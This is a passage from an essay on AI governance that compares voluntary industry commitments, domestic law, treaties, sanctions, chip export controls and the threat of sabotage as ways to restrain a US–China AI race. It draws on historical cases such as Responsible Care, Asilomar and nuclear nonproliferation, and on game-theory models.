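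Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after it began. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, but few companies joined or left, so that comparison relied on little data. They are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, which members could have mistaken for a success of the programme.

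King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership in the programme to hide their lack of effort. Outsiders could not easily tell which members were trying hard and which had only signed up, so a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. Honest companies might then see less point in making an effort.

The American nuclear power industry's programme seems to have done better. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had fewer members, regulation limited competition among them, and a government regulator supported it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that it had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck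 School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and on impartial compliance checks.

The White House accord falls between the two. It provides for independent auditors, which Responsible Care at first lacked, but the auditors report to the company's own board, and no regulator is ready to act on their findings.

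### A pause that held

Biologists once paused some of their research without inspectors or fines. In the early 1970s they had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria could spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists to put off several kinds of experiment. The Center for Genetics and Society calls this self-imposed moratorium on basic research unprecedented and says it worked. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar in California. They graded experiments by risk, kept the most dangerous off limits and allowed others to resume with suitable precautions.

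Some scientists had objected to the burden of precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety measures would delay progress against cancer, and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

The pause probably held partly because scientists had to give up little. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and ended with a meeting. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on government grants. They also published their results, so a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble using the results without revealing the violation.

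The pause was voluntary, but the scientists who kept it expected coercion if they failed. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg as later explaining that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". At Asilomar, one participant warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation, as Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* recounts. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the scientists' precautions mandatory for anyone it funded.

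Commercial interests were smaller and less visible than in AI. Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) applied for a patent on the main technique during the pause. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that someone who knew of the application kept quiet because the news would probably have scuttled the meeting. The patent later earned about $255 million. In 1977, while several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, UCSF researchers used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified for such work. The scientists of 1974 had kept to a mere request, but the UCSF researchers broke a rule at a time when a delay could lose them the race.

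Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. Scientists organised the meeting and governments made the treaty, yet the scientists kept their informal pause while the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty. Being legally binding did not make the treaty coercive, because nobody could detect or punish a violation. A seven-month pause today would set the leading AI company back by more than its whole lead over its American rivals, so it would need stronger backing than the scientists' pause did.

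### Treaties with and without enforcement

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) combined existing research to look for general lessons about treaties. According to Democracy Without Borders, they went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises evidence that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly had no measurable effect. In these other areas, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

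Enforcement depends on inspection, but inspection achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. The Paris Call provides for evaluations and shared warnings but has no stated penalty, so it is one of the kinds of agreement that did poorly.

The study can't show how much enforcement itself contributes, because governments that already intend to comply are more willing to accept penalties. Trade treaties also have a built-in punishment, since a country can answer a broken promise with a tariff. The studies of security treaties cover a few unusual cases. Poirier and Hoffman found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification. They think negotiation may change governments' attitudes, but some governments may have signed because they had already decided to change.

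Empty promises can even do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the study, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. Polluting companies may have joined Responsible Care for a similar reason.

### The sanctions that nobody sees

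Sanctions against countries building nuclear weapons appear to fail most of the time. In a book discussed in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on an existing programme, and the sanctions worked in three of them.

But a government that fears sanctions may never start a programme, and then nobody imposes any. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have most of their effect this way. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions much more likely. After that, countries that depended heavily on American trade, aid or protection no longer started weapons programmes, and only isolated governments with little to lose still did. Those governments had already decided that a bomb was worth the sanctions,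 which helps explain why sanctions seldom changed their minds. Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which had begun their programmes before the threat was credible and gave them up under American pressure.

According to Brown University's Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed. Sanctions don't explain the whole decline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was gaining members in the same years, and suppliers of nuclear technology had agreed to restrict exports. Miller controls for treaty membership, but one reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that the comparison of periods before and after 1976 might still pick up some of the treaty's influence. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which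 also tried to keep its allies from getting the bomb.

A threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly punished countries that gave up or limited their nuclear programmes. Libya surrendered its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran although Iran was complying with the agreement that had lifted them. Coe argues that rewards can fail for a similar reason, and that American offers did not stop France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whatever they did.

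For AI, this suggests that a threat to cut off chips would work best on countries that depend on American chips and have not yet started a frontier project. The threat would have to be credible before they started. China already has several frontier developers and is trying to make its own chips, so it looks more like the governments that sanctions failed to stop.

### When penalties go too far

Penalties can also stop developers from doing something useful. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines this using the race that Fernández Domingos and Han later turned into an experiment. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but an unsafe developer that wins may lose everything it has earned. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

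Suppose the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. A safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, but two safe developers each have an even chance of the prize. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round as each of two safe developers would, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Unsafe development is therefore better for both if the risk of disaster is below 33 percent.

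| Risk of disaster | What developers do without regulation | Effect of penalties on unsafe development |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Race, and both prefer this | Over-regulation: slower progress |
| 33% to 78% | Race, though both would do better if safe | Useful |
| Above 78% | Mostly develop safely | Mostly unnecessary |

In the middle range, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 percent and a stag hunt above that. Safety starts to spread by imitation at 78 percent because at that point a developer does better by being safe even if its rival is only 50 percent likely to be safe.

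These percentages are unsuitable for setting frontier AI policy, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer that causes it. If it also did everyone else harm worth nine times the value of the prize, safe development would be better for society at any risk above about 3 percent. The model is more useful for showing that a regulator has to know roughly how large the risk is. In a 2021 follow-up paper, Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers could avoid this problem in several scenarios, because rewards speed up safe work instead of slowing all unsafe work. A government could, for example, give careful developers cheaper computing power.

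Han and colleagues (2022) then proposed combining voluntary commitment with coercion in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and a government or the other developers punish only those that break their promise. Developers can therefore decline without being punished when the risk is low, while those that want to be safe can bind one another when it is high. At a 50 percent risk, two safe developers earn 0.5 each per round in units of the prize, two unsafe ones earn 0.375 each, and an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 0.75. Breaking a mutual promise therefore gains a developer 0.25, so any larger penalty makes it unprofitable.

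Voluntary commitment works if it is conditional, meaning that developers hold back only with others that have made the same promise. A developer that declines can't exploit the others, and it loses the benefits of mutual safety. Voluntary commitment is less suitable where a single reckless developer could harm the whole world, because that developer could decline. Society would then need a rule for developers that refuse to sign.

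### Chips as leverage

The main coercive measure between the United States and China so far has been export controls on chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues for tightening these controls. It estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed loopholes and stopped Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper tests, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

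Critics say that the export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that China's large state investments began years before the controls, and that finding better methods also takes a lot of computing power. It cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives of Chinese AI companies have also called the chip shortage a major constraint. This is good evidence that the controls slow China down, but not that they make China more willing to accept limits. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors.

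In the running example, a lead could make an agreement easier for one side and harder for the other. Suppose that, if both sides race, the controls cut China's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent.

| | Equal race | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both race, at q = 5% | −0.45 | 0.025 | −0.925 |
| Payoff if both race, at q = 15% | −1.35 | −0.925 | −1.775 |
| Confidence in the rival needed to hold back, at q = 15% | 63% | 72% | 46% |

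At a 15 percent risk, the United States needs more trust than China does to hold back, because it would probably win the race and so gives up more by not racing. At a 5 percent risk, the United States slightly prefers racing to mutual restraint, which is worth 0, so it would no longer want an agreement.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lead has the opposite effect. It makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard more willing to race, because a state that pauses in the model can still win. Chip controls are therefore more likely to help if the leader can slow down without losing its lead, and actually does so. If the leader uses the extra time to speed up, the laggard has no reason to believe that the leader is willing to hold back.

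The United States could use the controls as leverage by offering to relax them in return for verified limits. Anthropic's paper instead treats them as a way to stay ahead. By Miller's reasoning, China would then have no reason to hold back, since it would face the controls anyway. The leverage also shrinks as China learns to do without American chips, so an offer in 2027 would probably get more from China than the same offer in 2032.

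### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) described a more forceful kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. They suggest that states make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres far from cities.

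The idea has an advantage over ordinary sanctions because a state facing permanent defeat has a strong reason to act, so it is less likely to leave the punishment to others. In the running example, at a 5 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence, the side that held back can avoid a payoff of −1.40 by stopping its rival. If sabotage always works but may start a war as bad as losing control (−9), it is worthwhile when the chance of war is below about 16 percent. At a 15 percent risk of losing control, that limit rises to 24 percent.

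Sabotage also has to work often enough to deter the rival. If the owner of a ruined project loses 0.25, racing alone at a 5 percent risk stops being worthwhile only if sabotage succeeds at least two-thirds of the time.

Critics, including the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a government may not be able to tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance. It may also miss progress from better algorithms. An attack on an AI project might delay it by only a few months if its owner has copies of the weights and other data centres. A state that expected an attack could hide its project, move it underground or hurry to finish first, all of which would make the race more dangerous. Each side might also believe that the other would not risk a war over a computer program.

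Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence is still the best option. They argue that a threat does not have to be certain to discourage a government, and that Cold War red lines were often vague too. But MAIM needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty. A government that could see its rival's projects clearly enough to attack the right one at the right time could probably also tell whether the rival was keeping an agreement. The threat of sabotage may be most useful as a reason to negotiate, since both sides would prefer inspections to attacks on their data centres.

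### Whose rules?

When a government uses law to coerce its own developers, it matters who writes the law. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. People call this regulatory capture. According to Axios, Trump's adviser David Sacks has used the term to describe Amodei's plan for a federal law.

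Karpf makes a similar charge from the opposite side, arguing that Amodei's September proposals all favour Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Bank supervisors have influence because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have neither advantage. Karpf adds that if evaluators earn far less than the people they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

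Sacks and Karpf both distrust rules that the leading companies ask for, but the administration Sacks advises wants companies to police themselves, while Karpf wants firmer government control. Evidence of regulatory capture therefore isn't enough to decide whether to regulate. Companies also have influence when they are unregulated, and the White House accord gave them a large part in setting their own standards.

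The leading companies stand to gain from some rules. If every frontier developer has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, a company that is three months ahead keeps its lead. Expensive tests could also keep out smaller competitors. Amodei's proposed law would reduce that risk by covering only companies at or near the frontier, but a start-up would become subject to it just as it caught up.

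A rule can be good for both the public and a company that supports it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention was for American chemical exporters. Legislators can check a proposal by asking whether it would still be worth having if another company were ahead. They can also reduce the industry's influence over its inspectors by paying the inspectors from a public levy, letting the regulator choose who inspects which company, and making inspectors wait before working for a company they have inspected.

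### Choosing between them

A voluntary commitment is enough when restraint is brief and requires little sacrifice, few parties have to join, and each can see what the others are doing. Publishing safety tests or delaying a training run by a few weeks fits this description. Voluntary commitments can also start while legislators are still debating. Fear of legislation makes them stronger, as it did for biologists in 1974.

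Law works better than voluntary commitment when competitors would lose a lot by holding back and are under the same government. It can turn a prisoner's dilemma among American companies into a game in which each company does better by holding back, and it removes the antitrust problem that companies would face if they agreed to pause on their own. But it requires a regulator that understands the risk, and penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. It also does little to restrain foreign rivals, and that may be the companies' main reason for opposing it.

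Sanctions work better against a country that depends on the countries imposing them and has not yet committed to racing. They are a poor way to force the United States or China into an agreement, because each can retaliate and neither depends enough on the other. Sabotage is even worse as a regular means of enforcement, because one mistake could start a war. A government might still use it if it believed a rival was about to build an uncontrollable system.

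The most promising mix of coercion and voluntary commitment for the United States and China is an agreement that both join freely and that sets the penalties in advance. Each government would bind its own companies by law. The United States could release an agreed number of chips to China each quarter after inspectors confirmed that both sides were within their limits, and stop the next delivery if China was not. China would need something similar to withhold, such as the rare earth metals it exports to American manufacturers. A side that cheated would lose a quarter's supplies, and the other side could impose that penalty without persuading other countries to join in.
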